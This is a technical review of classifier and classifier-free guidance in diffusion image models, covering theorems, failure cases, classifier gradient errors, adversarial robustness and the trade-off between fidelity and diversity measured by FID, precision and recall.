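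Randomly placed centres usually satisfy the condition in a space with many dimensions, because randomly chosen directions there are nearly perpendicular. With only two classes, the theorem holds without any condition on the centres.

The proof follows the inner product $\langle x, \mu_y - \mu_{y'}\rangle$, which measures how far the sample leans towards the target and away from one rival class. Without guidance, this quantity changes at a certain rate. Guidance adds at least

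$$\eta\, u\,\big(1 - p_u(y \mid x)\big)\big(\|\mu_y - \mu_0\|^2 - 3\varepsilon\big)$$

to that rate, where $\eta$ is the extra weight. The condition on $\varepsilon$ ensures that this is never negative. The guided sample therefore leans away from every rival at least as much as its unguided counterpart, and its class probability is at least as high.

Li and Jiao present their two-class example as a case where this inequality fails. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because Wu and colleagues assume one normal distribution per class, while Li and Jiao's target class is a mixture of two. When two classes have one normal distribution each, the direction that raises the class probability is the same everywhere, so an early push can't become a disadvantage later. In Li and Jiao's example, that direction reverses at zero.

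### Three classes in a row

Wu and colleagues also give an example in which strong guidance backfires. Three equally common classes have centres at $-\mu$, $0$ and $\mu$ in a plane, and guidance targets the middle class. The centres lie on one line, so the perpendicularity condition fails.

With weak guidance, samples of the middle class gather more tightly around its centre. Above a critical strength, samples near the centre move outwards and samples far away move inwards, so the class splits into two clusters on opposite sides of the centre. The gap between them widens as the guidance gets stronger. Because the clusters lie towards the neighbouring classes, the probability of the middle class falls.

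Some samples get worse because the steps are too large. Guidance pushes each sample towards the centre, but if the push is too long, the sample jumps over the centre and lands farther away on the other side. The next push sends it back. Wu and colleagues find that the split disappears for the deterministic sampler in continuous time, where a sample can approach the centre but not jump over it. They also saw the split in simulations of DDPM with finite steps.

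We can work out roughly where the split begins. Close to the centre, a guided step of size $\delta$ multiplies the sample's position along the line by

$$1 - \delta\,\eta\,u^2\|\mu\|^2\,\frac{2E}{1+2E}, \qquad E = e^{-u^2\|\mu\|^2/2}.$$

If this factor is below $-1$, each jump ends farther out than it began. Wu and colleagues used $\mu = (2,2)$, so $\|\mu\|^2 = 8$. At the end of the run, where $u = 1$, the factor falls below $-1$ at a guidance strength of about 71 for steps of 0.1 and about 177 for steps of 0.04. This fits their plots for strengths of 1, 100 and 200, where the finer steps need much stronger guidance to split the class.

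Those strengths are far above the values people use for pictures, but the threshold depends on the data. If the classes are closer together, with $\|\mu\|^2 = 3$, the threshold falls to about 22 for steps of 0.1. It is also inversely proportional to step length, so samplers that take few steps are the most at risk of exceeding it.

The example's symmetry hides a different problem that small steps don't fix. Suppose the target stays at 0 but the other two classes are at $-2$ and $+1$ on a line, all with variance 1 and all equally common. Without guidance, a deterministic path that starts at 0 ends at 0, where the target's class probability is 0.574. With exact scores and $w = 1$, the path computed numerically moves right to about 0.12, then back to about 0.06, where the target's class probability is only 0.567.

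Guidance initially pushed this sample in the wrong direction. When the picture is almost all noise, the classifier can't predict where the sample will end up, so its gradient points away from the average of the class centres. That average lies to the left of the target, so the gradient pushes the sample right. The gradient responds only later to the class on the right, which the classifier is more likely to confuse with the target for a sample at 0. The drop in classifier score is small here, but it occurs even with perfect networks, continuous time and no random noise during sampling.

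This example also shows that Wu and colleagues' theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than the one they state. Their condition restricts only the inner products that involve the target class, but the proof also uses those between the other classes. If we move the target slightly off the line, perpendicular to it, the stated condition holds with $\mu_0$ at the origin, yet the class probability still falls. The proof works if all the centres are nearly perpendicular to one another, as randomly placed centres in many dimensions are.

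### Adapting guidance to the sample

If a fixed guidance weight helps some samples and harms others, an obvious response is to vary it. Li and Jiao suggest adaptive guidance as a practical use of their theory but don't propose a method. Jiao and colleagues mention that Galashov and colleagues (2025) learn the guidance weight as a function of the condition and the noise level. Two samples with the same condition still get the same weight at the same noise level, so the weight adapts to the condition more than to the individual sample.

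In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) adapt guidance to each picture by changing its target but not its strength. At each step, a classifier finds the most probable class for the current noisy picture, and the sampler guides the picture towards that class, so the target can change as the picture develops.

Triaridis and colleagues aim to reduce hallucinations, meaning pictures that could not occur in the real data, such as a hand with two thumbs. Earlier work traced many of these to learned scores that are too smooth between clusters of data, so that samples get stuck halfway. Triaridis and colleagues argue that a fixed target can make this problem worse. If the starting noise doesn't suit the requested class, the sampler has to make large corrections. The network's errors grow with the size of the correction, so the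 sample may overshoot or fall short.

The tests used two sets of simple drawings and a set of photographs of hands, with 25 DDIM steps. In the "single shapes" set, every real picture contains one kind of shape, so a picture that mixes kinds is a hallucination. In the "mixed shapes" set, a picture that repeats a shape is a hallucination. The table gives the reduction in the number of hallucinations compared with unguided sampling. The filter is an earlier method that detects and discards suspicious samples, here at a rate of 10%.

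| Data | Filter | Classifier guidance | Dynamic Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shapes | 11.6% | 11.1% | 74.2% |
| Mixed shapes | 17.6% | −1.9% | 73.0% |
| Hands | 9.2% ± 6.0 | 17.8% ± 17.9 | 45.1% ± 5.4 |

The negative figure means that ordinary classifier guidance slightly increased the number of hallucinations. This is weak evidence of harm, because going from 52 flawed pictures to 53 would give the same percentage. For hands, the uncertainty is as large as the benefit. The gains from Dynamic Guidance are much larger than these uncertainties.

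Triaridis and colleagues could not define hallucinations exactly on ImageNet, so they measured precision and Inception Score instead. In the best setting, Dynamic Guidance raised precision by 8 points and Inception Score by 5 over ordinary classifier guidance, without a significant loss of recall.

This comparison somewhat favours Dynamic Guidance. Ordinary classifier guidance has to produce a class chosen in advance, even if the starting noise is poorly suited to it. Dynamic Guidance can produce whichever class is nearest. A user who wants a spaniel can't accept a cat instead, but neither precision nor Inception Score penalises that change of class.

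Dynamic Guidance can still help with a fixed request if the alternatives it chooses among are more specific than the request. For text-to-image models, Triaridis and colleagues let the sampler choose among more detailed versions of the same description, and every participant in their user study saw fewer hallucinations with the method than without it. But all these results are net changes in the number of flawed pictures, so Dynamic Guidance could still spoil some pictures while repairing a larger number of others.

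## What a learned classifier adds: errors that guidance exploits

Much of the damage described so far would occur even with a perfect classifier, which the theorem on the average reciprocal assumes. A trained classifier adds another way for pictures to degrade, in which its score rises while the picture gets worse.

### How guidance selects errors

Split the classifier's log-probability into the truth and an error:

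$$\log p_\phi(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \zeta(x).$$

Suppose that over samples from the base model the error $\zeta$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$, and is independent of the true class probability. Tilting with this classifier at scale $s$ multiplies the density of each picture by $p(y \mid x)^s$ and also by $e^{s\zeta}$. The density of the error is then proportional to

$$e^{-\zeta^2/2v \,+\, s\zeta} = e^{s^2v/2}\; e^{-(\zeta - sv)^2/2v}.$$

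The errors on tilted samples are again Gaussian with variance $v$, but their mean rises from zero on base samples to $sv$, because tilting favours pictures that the classifier overrates.

If the standard deviation is 0.2, then $v = 0.04$. At $s = 1$ the average error is 0.04, so the classifier typically overstates the class probability by about 4%. At $s = 10$ the average error is 0.4, an overstatement of about 49%. Only one base sample in 44 has an error that large.

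The table adds this error to the earlier worked example, in which the base is a standard normal distribution and the true class probability peaks at 2. (The error has to depend on some further feature of the sample, since $x$ alone fixes the true probability there.)

| Scale $s$ | True log class probability | Average error | KL due to the true gain | KL due to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
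| 4 | −0.18 | 0.16 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 10 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

Between $s = 4$ and $s = 10$ the true log-probability rises by 0.12 and the error by 0.24, so two thirds of the apparent gain is error. An independent error doesn't lower the true class probability, but selecting for it does harm by moving samples away from the base distribution by an extra $s^2v/2$ (last column). At $s = 10$ this is nearly as much movement as the real improvement required. The pictures acquire unusual features that don't raise their true class probability.

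The last row also shows where the assumption of independence fails. The true log-probability and the error add up to 0.34, which would be a probability of 1.4, but a real classifier can't output more than 1. Among pictures with an output close to 1, the error must therefore be largest where the true probability is lowest, and guidance can then lower the true probability as well.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 99.9% of base samples are ordinary pictures to which the classifier correctly gives a class probability of 0.6. The other 0.1% have an odd texture, and the classifier gives them a probability of 1, though the true value is 0.3. The odd pictures make up only 0.2% of the tilted distribution at $s = 1$, but 14% at $s = 10$ and 96% at $s = 20$. At $s = 10$, the classifier's average output has risen from 0.60 to 0.66, while the average true probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.56.

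### Accurate labels, inaccurate gradients

The tilted distribution depends on the size of the classifier's error, but the sampler follows the gradient, and a tiny error can have a steep slope. Add a ripple of height $1/n$ and frequency $n$ to the log-probability:

$$\log p_\phi(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{n}\sin(nx).$$

The gradient is then wrong by $\cos(nx)$, which ranges between $-1$ and $1$ however large $n$ is. At $n = 1000$ the classifier's probabilities are off by at most 0.1%, and it assigns practically the same labels as a perfect classifier, but the error in its gradient is as large as at $n = 10$. If the ripple has height $1/\sqrt n$ instead, its slope grows like $\sqrt n$ even though its height still shrinks to zero.

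In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu turn this idea into a theorem. They measure a classifier's excess cross-entropy loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest possible value and equals the average KL divergence of its label probabilities from the true ones. They measure its guidance error as the average squared distance between its gradient and the true gradient on samples of the wanted class. For any data whose class probability is differentiable and not always 0 or 1, they construct classifiers whose excess loss shrinks to zero while the guidance error stays above a fixed level. In another version, the guidance error grows without limit.

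They checked this on points from a standard normal distribution in the plane, where the true probability of class 1 is $0.5 + 0.3\tanh(x_1)$. Wherever this probability was below 0.7, they multiplied it by $1 + \delta_n \sin(nx_1)$.

| Ripple height $\delta_n$ | Frequency $n$ | Excess loss | Guidance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 10 | $2\times10^{-3}$ | 0.34 |
| $1/n$ | 1000 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.34 |
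| $1/\sqrt n$ | 10 | $2\times10^{-2}$ | 4 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 1000 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 330 |

The true gradient in this example has an average squared length of about 0.18. Even with the smaller ripple, the error is almost twice as large as the true gradient, although any practitioner would regard the loss as perfect.

Sahu and colleagues add that no such construction exists when the class is certain for every picture, because any change to the probabilities would make the KL divergence infinite. This looks mistaken. If the true probability is 1 everywhere, a classifier that outputs $1 - (1+\sin(nx))/(2n)$ has an excess loss of at most about $1/n$, but its gradient still swings between about $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. So a classifier with low loss can have wrong gradients even on clean photographs with an obvious class.

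A large guidance error doesn't always ruin the samples. With a random sampler, very fine steps and a very fine ripple, the noise carries the sample back and forth over many crests, and the pushes mostly cancel. A deterministic sampler has no noise to make them cancel. Suppose it would otherwise move a sample along a line at constant speed $a$, and the ripple adds $\cos(nx)$ to that speed. If $a$ is above 1, the average speed drops to $\sqrt{a^2-1}$, which is a 13% loss at $a = 2$. If $a$ is below 1, the sample gets stuck near a crest of the ripple, no matter how low the crests are.

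### What smoothness buys

The ripples are harmful because they bend so sharply. A ripple of height $h$ and frequency $n$ has slopes of up to $hn$ and a curvature of up to $hn^2$. If the curvature cannot exceed some limit $K$, then $n^2 \le K/h$, and the squared slope is at most

$$h^2 n^2 \le hK.$$

Now a lower ripple must also have gentler slopes. The excess loss is proportional to $h^2$, so if the excess loss equals $\varepsilon^2$, the height $h$ and the squared error in the gradient are both of order $\varepsilon$.

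The positive theorem of Sahu and colleagues has the same form. It requires data within a bounded region, as pixel values are, and a classifier that is roughly as smooth as the true class probability at each noise level. That is a natural requirement, because adding noise to the data smooths the true class probability. If the excess loss at noise level $t$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then, apart from logarithmic terms,

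$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla \log p_t(y \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C\,\varepsilon\, d}{\sigma_t^2\; p(y)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the added noise, $p(y)$ is the frequency of the class and $C$ is a constant. The guidance error shrinks with the square root of the excess loss, so cutting the excess loss by a factor of 100 guarantees only a tenfold reduction in the error. A matching example shows that no better rate is possible under these conditions.

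For photographs, the theorem mainly identifies what matters. It applies only if $\varepsilon \le p(y)/\sqrt2$. With a thousand equally common classes, that means an excess loss of at most $5\times10^{-7}$, averaged over all noised pictures, which is extremely hard to achieve for a classifier that must distinguish similar dog breeds. The theorem also does not establish whether trained networks are smooth enough.

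Sahu and colleagues use the guidance error to bound how far the finished samples are from the real class, but only at a guidance scale of 1. They leave larger scales to future work because it is unclear what distribution the sampler should produce there. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by $s$ multiplies its squared error by $s^2$, so the same classifier contributes 100 times as much squared error at $s = 10$ as at $s = 1$.

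Their test of the positive result used two normal distributions in the plane. They fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to between 50 and 5,000 samples and derived the classifier from the fit. The excess loss and the guidance error both fell as the number of samples grew. But the fitted model has the same form as the data, so it could hardly produce ripples. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a neural network trained on pictures, which is far more flexible, would produce them.

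### Confident classifiers and poor pictures

Researchers working with images had reported such failures before this theory existed. In *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023) show ImageNet samples that the classifier labels with high confidence even though their features are poor. For example, ordinary guidance towards "leopard" produces a picture without a proper leopard face. They suggest two causes. First, the gradient for a single class contains noise that raises the classifier's output without adding anything a person would recognise. Second, raising one class's probability lowers the others, because the probabilities sum to 1, and this suppresses features that the class shares with similar classes, such as the many features leopards share with tigers.

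Their remedy, Progressive Guidance, follows a weighted sum of the gradients for all classes:

$$\sum_i a_i\, \nabla \log p_\phi(y_i \mid x_t), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

The weights depend on how similar the classes are. Dinh and colleagues had ChatGPT write a description of each class, then used CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as vectors, to compare the descriptions. When the target is "leopard", the weights start at 0.0022 for leopard, 0.0016 for tiger and 0.0014 for panther, with the remaining weight spread over the other classes. Each step then closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the target's weight and 1. Leopard's weight is 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end.

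Part of the effect may come from weaker guidance at the start. The weighted sum is zero when the classifier's probabilities equal the weights. At high noise the classifier can barely distinguish the classes, so its probabilities are nearly even, and the weights are nearly even too. But the choice of related classes also matters. On an unconditional model of 64-pixel pictures, ordinary guidance had an FID of 6.4 and Progressive Guidance had 5.2. With the same schedule but equal starting weights for all classes, the FID was 16.4.

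To measure exploitation, Dinh and colleagues had several separately trained classifiers label the finished pictures. If a picture scores well only because of a quirk in the guiding classifier, the others are less likely to assign it the intended class. The first comparison was between ordinary guidance and Progressive Guidance on 256-pixel pictures, with the guidance scales adjusted so that the methods had nearly the same FID. The other classifiers assigned the intended class to 79.7% of pictures from ordinary guidance and 85.0% of pictures from Progressive Guidance. In a second comparison, at the same FID, the figure was 83.3% for a stronger version of classifier guidance and 87.1% for classifier-free guidance.

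This is the expected result if some guided pictures fit only the guiding classifier. Fewer than a fifth of them may have been exploits, because such classifiers also mislabel real photographs, and the comparison doesn't report how often. Pictures that are more typical of their class are also easier to label, and the methods could differ in how typical their pictures are even at equal FID. Exploits could also be more common than the test shows, because it misses any quirk that the whole bank shares with the guiding classifier.

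The classifier's influence is easier to isolate in simple data. Zhao and Schwing generated points from two narrow classes at $+1$ and $-1$. They kept the unconditional model and starting noise the same and changed only the classifier, which completely changed the sampling paths. With a linear classifier at scale 1, a substantial share of the samples meant for one class ended up in the other. They then used two branching shapes in the plane, too closely intertwined for a linear classifier to separate. At high scales most samples landed in the right class, but some ended up far from any real data.

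They conclude that the classifier's behaviour has the largest effect on the result. Their evidence for classifier guidance comes from synthetic data and handwritten digits, and they chose the linear classifiers because they expected these to perform poorly. Their remedy is to train a second network that moves finished samples towards nearby real ones, leaving the classifier unchanged. This helped on their test data, but it corrects the errors only after sampling and requires another round of training.

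### Calibration as a guide to better gradients

Nobody can check a classifier's gradient on photographs, because the true gradient is unknown. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore measured calibration instead. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of pictures with similar confidence. The researchers averaged this error over the sampling run.

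One experiment compared the classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol, trained on noised pictures, with ResNet, a standard image classifier trained on clean ones. ResNet received the current estimate of the clean picture. Each FID comes from 10,000 pictures.

| Guiding classifier | Calibration error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noised pictures | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| ResNet | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| ResNet early, noise-trained classifier late | 0.28 | 6.94 |

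Surprisingly, the classifier trained for the task was better calibrated than ResNet only in the last fifth of the run, when little noise remained. ResNet was better calibrated at higher noise levels.

Ma and colleagues also made ResNet smoother by replacing the ReLU function in its units with Softplus. ReLU is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero, while Softplus's slope changes gradually. With the smoothest version they tried, the calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.07 and the FID from 7.17 to 6.61.

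These results fit the theory of Sahu and colleagues, but good calibration alone cannot ensure good guidance. With a thousand equally common classes, a classifier that assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to every class for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its gradient is zero, so it gives no guidance. Ma and colleagues prove that accurate estimates lead to accurate gradients under smoothness conditions, but they also assume that the true density stays above a fixed positive value throughout the region. Sahu and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes data with nearly empty regions.

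One of the larger improvements came from a change that makes the guidance less faithful to Bayes' rule. A classifier computes a raw output $f_i$ for each class, and the log-probability of class $y$ is

$$f_y(x) - \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}.$$

When the classifier is nearly certain of $y$, the gradients of the two terms cancel and guidance weakens. Ma and colleagues multiplied the outputs inside the sum by 0.5, which leaves half of the gradient of $f_y$ even at full certainty. The FID fell from 6.20 to 5.27, a bigger drop than smoothing gave. The modified gradient is no longer the gradient of a log class probability, so a better FID does not prove that the gradients are more accurate.

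With all the changes combined, an off-the-shelf ResNet reached an FID of 2.19 on 50,000 128×128 images, compared with 2.97 for the noise-trained classifier and 5.91 without guidance. Using the off-the-shelf model also avoids the more than 200 GPU hours it took to train the noise-trained classifier.

### Classifiers trained against attacks

An adversarial attack changes a picture so slightly that people barely notice, yet the classifier mislabels it. A common method repeatedly moves the picture along the gradient of the classifier's loss. To get a particular label, the attacker moves the picture up the gradient of that label's log-probability, which is also the direction of guidance. The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks each training picture and trains the classifier to label the attacked version correctly.

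This constrains the gradient in a way that ordinary training does not. If the attack can move a picture by a small distance $r$, the highest loss it can reach is approximately

$$L(x) + r\,\|\nabla L(x)\|.$$

Since $L$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label, its gradient is the guidance gradient with the sign reversed. The training therefore directly penalises large guidance gradients. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had already found that the gradients of such robust classifiers look meaningful to people. Following them adds visible features of the class, while following an ordinary classifier's gradient adds something closer to noise.

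Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, applied this to diffusion models. An existing robust classifier would not have worked, because the guiding classifier has to handle every noise level. They trained a classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's architecture from scratch on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. They added a random amount of noise to each training picture, then attacked the result in up to seven steps, moving it a total distance of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the 49,152 pixel values, that is about 0.002 per value. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier gave a wrong label, because full attacks on very noisy pictures would have overwhelmed the classifier early in training.

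They argue that any change to the gradients of such a classifier must affect its training loss. This effect is negligible for very fine ripples, because the formula above holds only if the slope continues over the distance $r$. A ripple much finer than $r$ raises the worst loss by little more than its own height. Adversarial training therefore doesn't rule out the constructions of Sahu and colleagues. It acts on slopes that add up over a distance, which are also the slopes that can push a random sampler off course.

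On 50,000 pictures, the robust classifier lowered the FID slightly, from 2.97 to 2.85. Human judgements showed a clearer difference. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same class and random seed, but one was guided by the ordinary classifier and the other by the robust one. About 25 people per pair said which picture was more realistic and closer to its description, or that the two were the same. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. Among people who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust classifier's picture in 123 pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 63, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

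Better gradients probably do make better pictures, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing adversarial features. Each classifier ran at the scale that gave it the best FID, 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, so guidance strength differed too. The robust classifier may need a larger scale for the same push because adversarial training shortens the gradient. This explanation is simpler than Kawar and colleagues' view that a scale of 1 is closer to theory. Their base model already received the class label, and with exact networks such a model needs no classifier guidance. The ordinary classifier also clearly won a few pairs, mostly through better lighting, colour and focus.

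More recent work on flow models, which turn noise into pictures along deterministic paths, supports adversarial training. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) ran a trained flow backwards from real pictures to find where its intermediate samples should be. They then trained a classifier to distinguish those from the intermediate samples the model actually produces, and used the classifier's gradient to correct the model's samples. Extra correction steps helped only erratically without adversarial training, but with it, one correction lowered the FID on small pictures from 4.34 to 3.57. A network trained to estimate the score directly did slightly better, at 3.45, so even a robust classifier was not the best source of gradients for this task.

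### Why a scale of 10 could still work

Dhariwal and Nichol took only one of these precautions, training the classifier on noisy images. When they raised the scale, the classifier's confidence and the visible match to the class still increased together, as with the corgis at scale 10. If guidance had mainly been exploiting the classifier's errors, its confidence should have risen more than the visible match did.

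A classifier is harder to exploit during guided sampling than in a direct attack on a finished photograph, for several reasons. Kawar and colleagues point out that training on noisy images makes a classifier's gradients somewhat more meaningful to people, though less so than adversarial training does. The diffusion model also removes changes that are untypical of real pictures at every step, while in a direct attack there is usually nothing to counteract them. Because the classifier's errors differ between noise levels, a pattern that raises its output at one step may not raise it at the next.

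The corgis are therefore evidence against the idea that a large scale inevitably produces adversarial pictures. But they are selected examples from one class, judged by eye, and they show that typical pictures improved. Dinh and colleagues show individual pictures that went wrong. The same sampler can produce both results, as in the made-up example above, where 86% of the samples at $s = 10$ were still ordinary pictures. Neither group had people count the pictures that an ordinary classifier spoils at each scale, so the share for real samplers remains unknown.

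## Fidelity, diversity and the choice of judge

Guidance can make a set of pictures less diverse without making any single picture worse. Suppose 80% of real spaniel photographs are clear portraits with a class probability of 0.95, and the other 20% show the dog from behind or far away, with a class probability of 0.5. In the tilted distribution, these harder views make up 12% of the pictures at an extra weight of $w = 1$ and only 2% at $w = 4$. They become rare because they are harder to tell apart from other classes, even though they all show real spaniels and the probabilities are exact.

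The loss of variety may not bother someone who wants one picture of a spaniel, but Ho and Salimans warn that it could do harm in deployed models, particularly where the data already underrepresent something.

### Why guidance lowers entropy

Wu and colleagues proved that guidance reduces variety in a simple setting. They measured variety by differential entropy,

$$H(q) = -\int q(x)\log q(x)\,dx,$$

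which is high for a spread-out distribution and low for a concentrated one. Halving a distribution's width in one direction lowers its entropy by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

Under the theorem, a guided DDIM run never has higher entropy than an unguided one, at any point in the run and for any guidance strength. The result requires exact scores and continuous time. Each class must be a single normal distribution with positive probability, and all classes must share the same invertible covariance. The starting distributions need densities and finite entropies, and the guided run must not start with higher entropy than the unguided one. The class centres can lie anywhere, unlike in the same researchers' theorem on confidence.

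The reason is fairly simple. When samples move with velocity $v(x)$, their entropy changes at the rate $\mathbb E[\nabla\cdot v(x)]$, the average rate at which neighbouring samples drift apart. For a single normal class, the unguided velocity is linear in $x$, so it contributes the same amount wherever the samples are. Guidance adds $\eta\,\nabla\log p_t(y\mid x)$ to the velocity, where $\eta$ is the strength, and so adds

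$$\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2 \log p_t(y \mid x)\big]$$

to the rate. With a shared covariance, $\log p_t(y\mid x)$ is a linear function minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. Such a function is concave, so this extra term is never positive. On average, guidance pulls neighbouring samples together.

The result also holds for finite DDIM steps if they are small enough, and stronger guidance requires smaller steps. With identity covariance, a largest squared centre length of 8 (as in the earlier three-class example) and a guidance strength of 10, each step must be shorter than about 0.006. Wu and colleagues have no entropy result for DDPM. The comparison is harder there because the fresh noise also raises the entropy, and raises it faster when the distribution is narrow.

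The argument can fail when a class doesn't follow a single normal distribution, and photographs of a class are unlikely to follow one. In Li and Jiao's example, the class has two humps, and guidance pushes samples near the midpoint apart. So for pictures the evidence has to come from measurements.

### The trade-off in numbers

Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect of guidance on ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for the other scores.

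| Base model | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.2 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.0 | 33 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.0 | 95 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.9 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.6 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.1 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

On the conditional model, a guidance scale of 1 raises precision by 0.13 and lowers recall by 0.11. Increasing the scale to 10 raises precision by only another 0.06 and lowers recall by another 0.20.

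With exact networks, the unconditional model guided at scale 1 would match the unguided conditional model. In practice, it scored worse than it did without guidance on every metric except recall. This agrees with what Dhariwal and Nichol saw when they inspected samples at that scale.

Kawar and colleagues tried more values of the scale, on a conditional model of 128-pixel pictures. These are their results for the ordinary classifier:

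| Scale $s$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

As the scale increases, each gain in precision comes with a larger loss in recall. Up to $s = 0.5$, precision rises slightly more than recall falls. Between $s = 2$ and $s = 4$, precision rises by 0.02 while recall falls by 0.09.

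Those results date from 2021 and 2022, but lack of variety is still a problem in newer models. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, generated four pictures for each of 500 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The average Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains, was 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 4. Guidance is not the only possible cause, since a specific prompt leaves less room for variety.

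### Why a moderate scale gives the best FID

With guidance at scales 1 and 10, Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional model has higher precision and lower recall than without guidance, but its FID is much better at scale 1 than at 10. They explain that FID depends on both fidelity and diversity, so it is best at an intermediate guidance scale.

The formula makes this more concrete. FID treats the Inception features of each set of pictures as a normal distribution. For a single feature with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in real pictures, and $m'$ and $\sigma'$ in generated ones, it is

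$$(m-m')^2 + (\sigma-\sigma')^2.$$

Suppose real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an imperfect model produces pictures with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.1. Suppose also that each unit of guidance raises the mean by 0.5 and reduces the standard deviation by 0.2. The distance is 0.26 without guidance, 0.01 at $w = 1$, 0.34 at $w = 2$ and 1.25 at $w = 3$. In this example, guidance first corrects the model's errors and then overshoots.

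If the conditional model were exact, the distance would be zero without guidance, and guidance could only increase it. So when a conditional model gets its best FID at a positive guidance weight, guidance must be compensating for some flaw in the model or the sampler.

Ho and Salimans's results for classifier-free guidance show the same pattern. The table gives their 128-pixel results with 256 sampling steps.

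| Extra weight $w$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 7.27 | 4.53 | 2.43 | 7.86 | 21.53 |
| Inception Score | 82 | 106 | 158 | 298 | 421 |

(Their text describes FID as "monotonically decreasing" with $w$ beyond its best value, but the reported numbers increase.) Their 64-pixel model had a much better unguided FID of 1.80, and its FID was best at $w = 0.1$. That fits the idea that a more accurate model needs less correction, although the two models differ in other ways.

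For the same model, choosing $w$ by FID therefore gives a very different setting from choosing it by Inception Score. FID is best at $w = 0.3$, while Inception Score is still rising at $w = 4$, where FID is about three times as high as without guidance.

### Does guidance attack the judge?

Ho and Salimans suspected that guidance improves Inception Score and FID by fooling classifiers, because it resembles an adversarial attack. The guiding classifier is not the Inception network used to compute these metrics, so images that fool the guiding classifier would also have to fool Inception. That is plausible, because adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others.

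"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" raises a related concern that guided diffusion models may do well on classifier-based metrics because they have started to resemble GANs. A GAN's generator also learns by following the gradients of a classifier, and GANs were already known to do well on these metrics.

They developed classifier-free guidance to find out. It uses the noise prediction

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

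No step follows the gradient of an image classifier, yet the scores in the table above show the same trade-off. A sampler can therefore raise these scores a great deal without attacking a classifier.

The best results of the two guidance methods give a rough indication of how much classifier guidance gains by fooling the Inception network. At 128 pixels, classifier guidance reached an FID of 2.97. Classifier-free guidance reached 3.02 when Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to make the computation comparable, and 2.43 at 256 steps. If fooling the network had accounted for most of the gain, classifier guidance should have done clearly better than classifier-free guidance, which can't do this. But the two models were trained differently, so fooling the network may still account for a smaller part of the gain.

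The experiment also can't show that the scores measure what people want. If the score estimates were exact, the two methods would have the same target, so classifier-free guidance also favours pictures that are easy to classify. A picture can score highly without fooling the classifier, because it clearly shows a spaniel, and the set can still lose its awkward views of spaniels. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided pictures had saturated colours.

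### What different judges reward

Inception Score is the judge most closely tied to what guidance does. If $p(y\mid x)$ denotes the Inception network's label probabilities for a picture and $p(y)$ their average over the whole set, the score is

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and the network gives each picture's class the same confidence and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The Inception Score is then 16 at a confidence of 0.5, 362 at 0.9 and 882 at 0.99. Few people would see a difference between pictures at 0.9 and 0.99, but the score more than doubles.

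The Inception Score rewards confident classification "by design", as Ho and Salimans put it, so a higher score is weak evidence that guidance has improved the pictures in any other respect.

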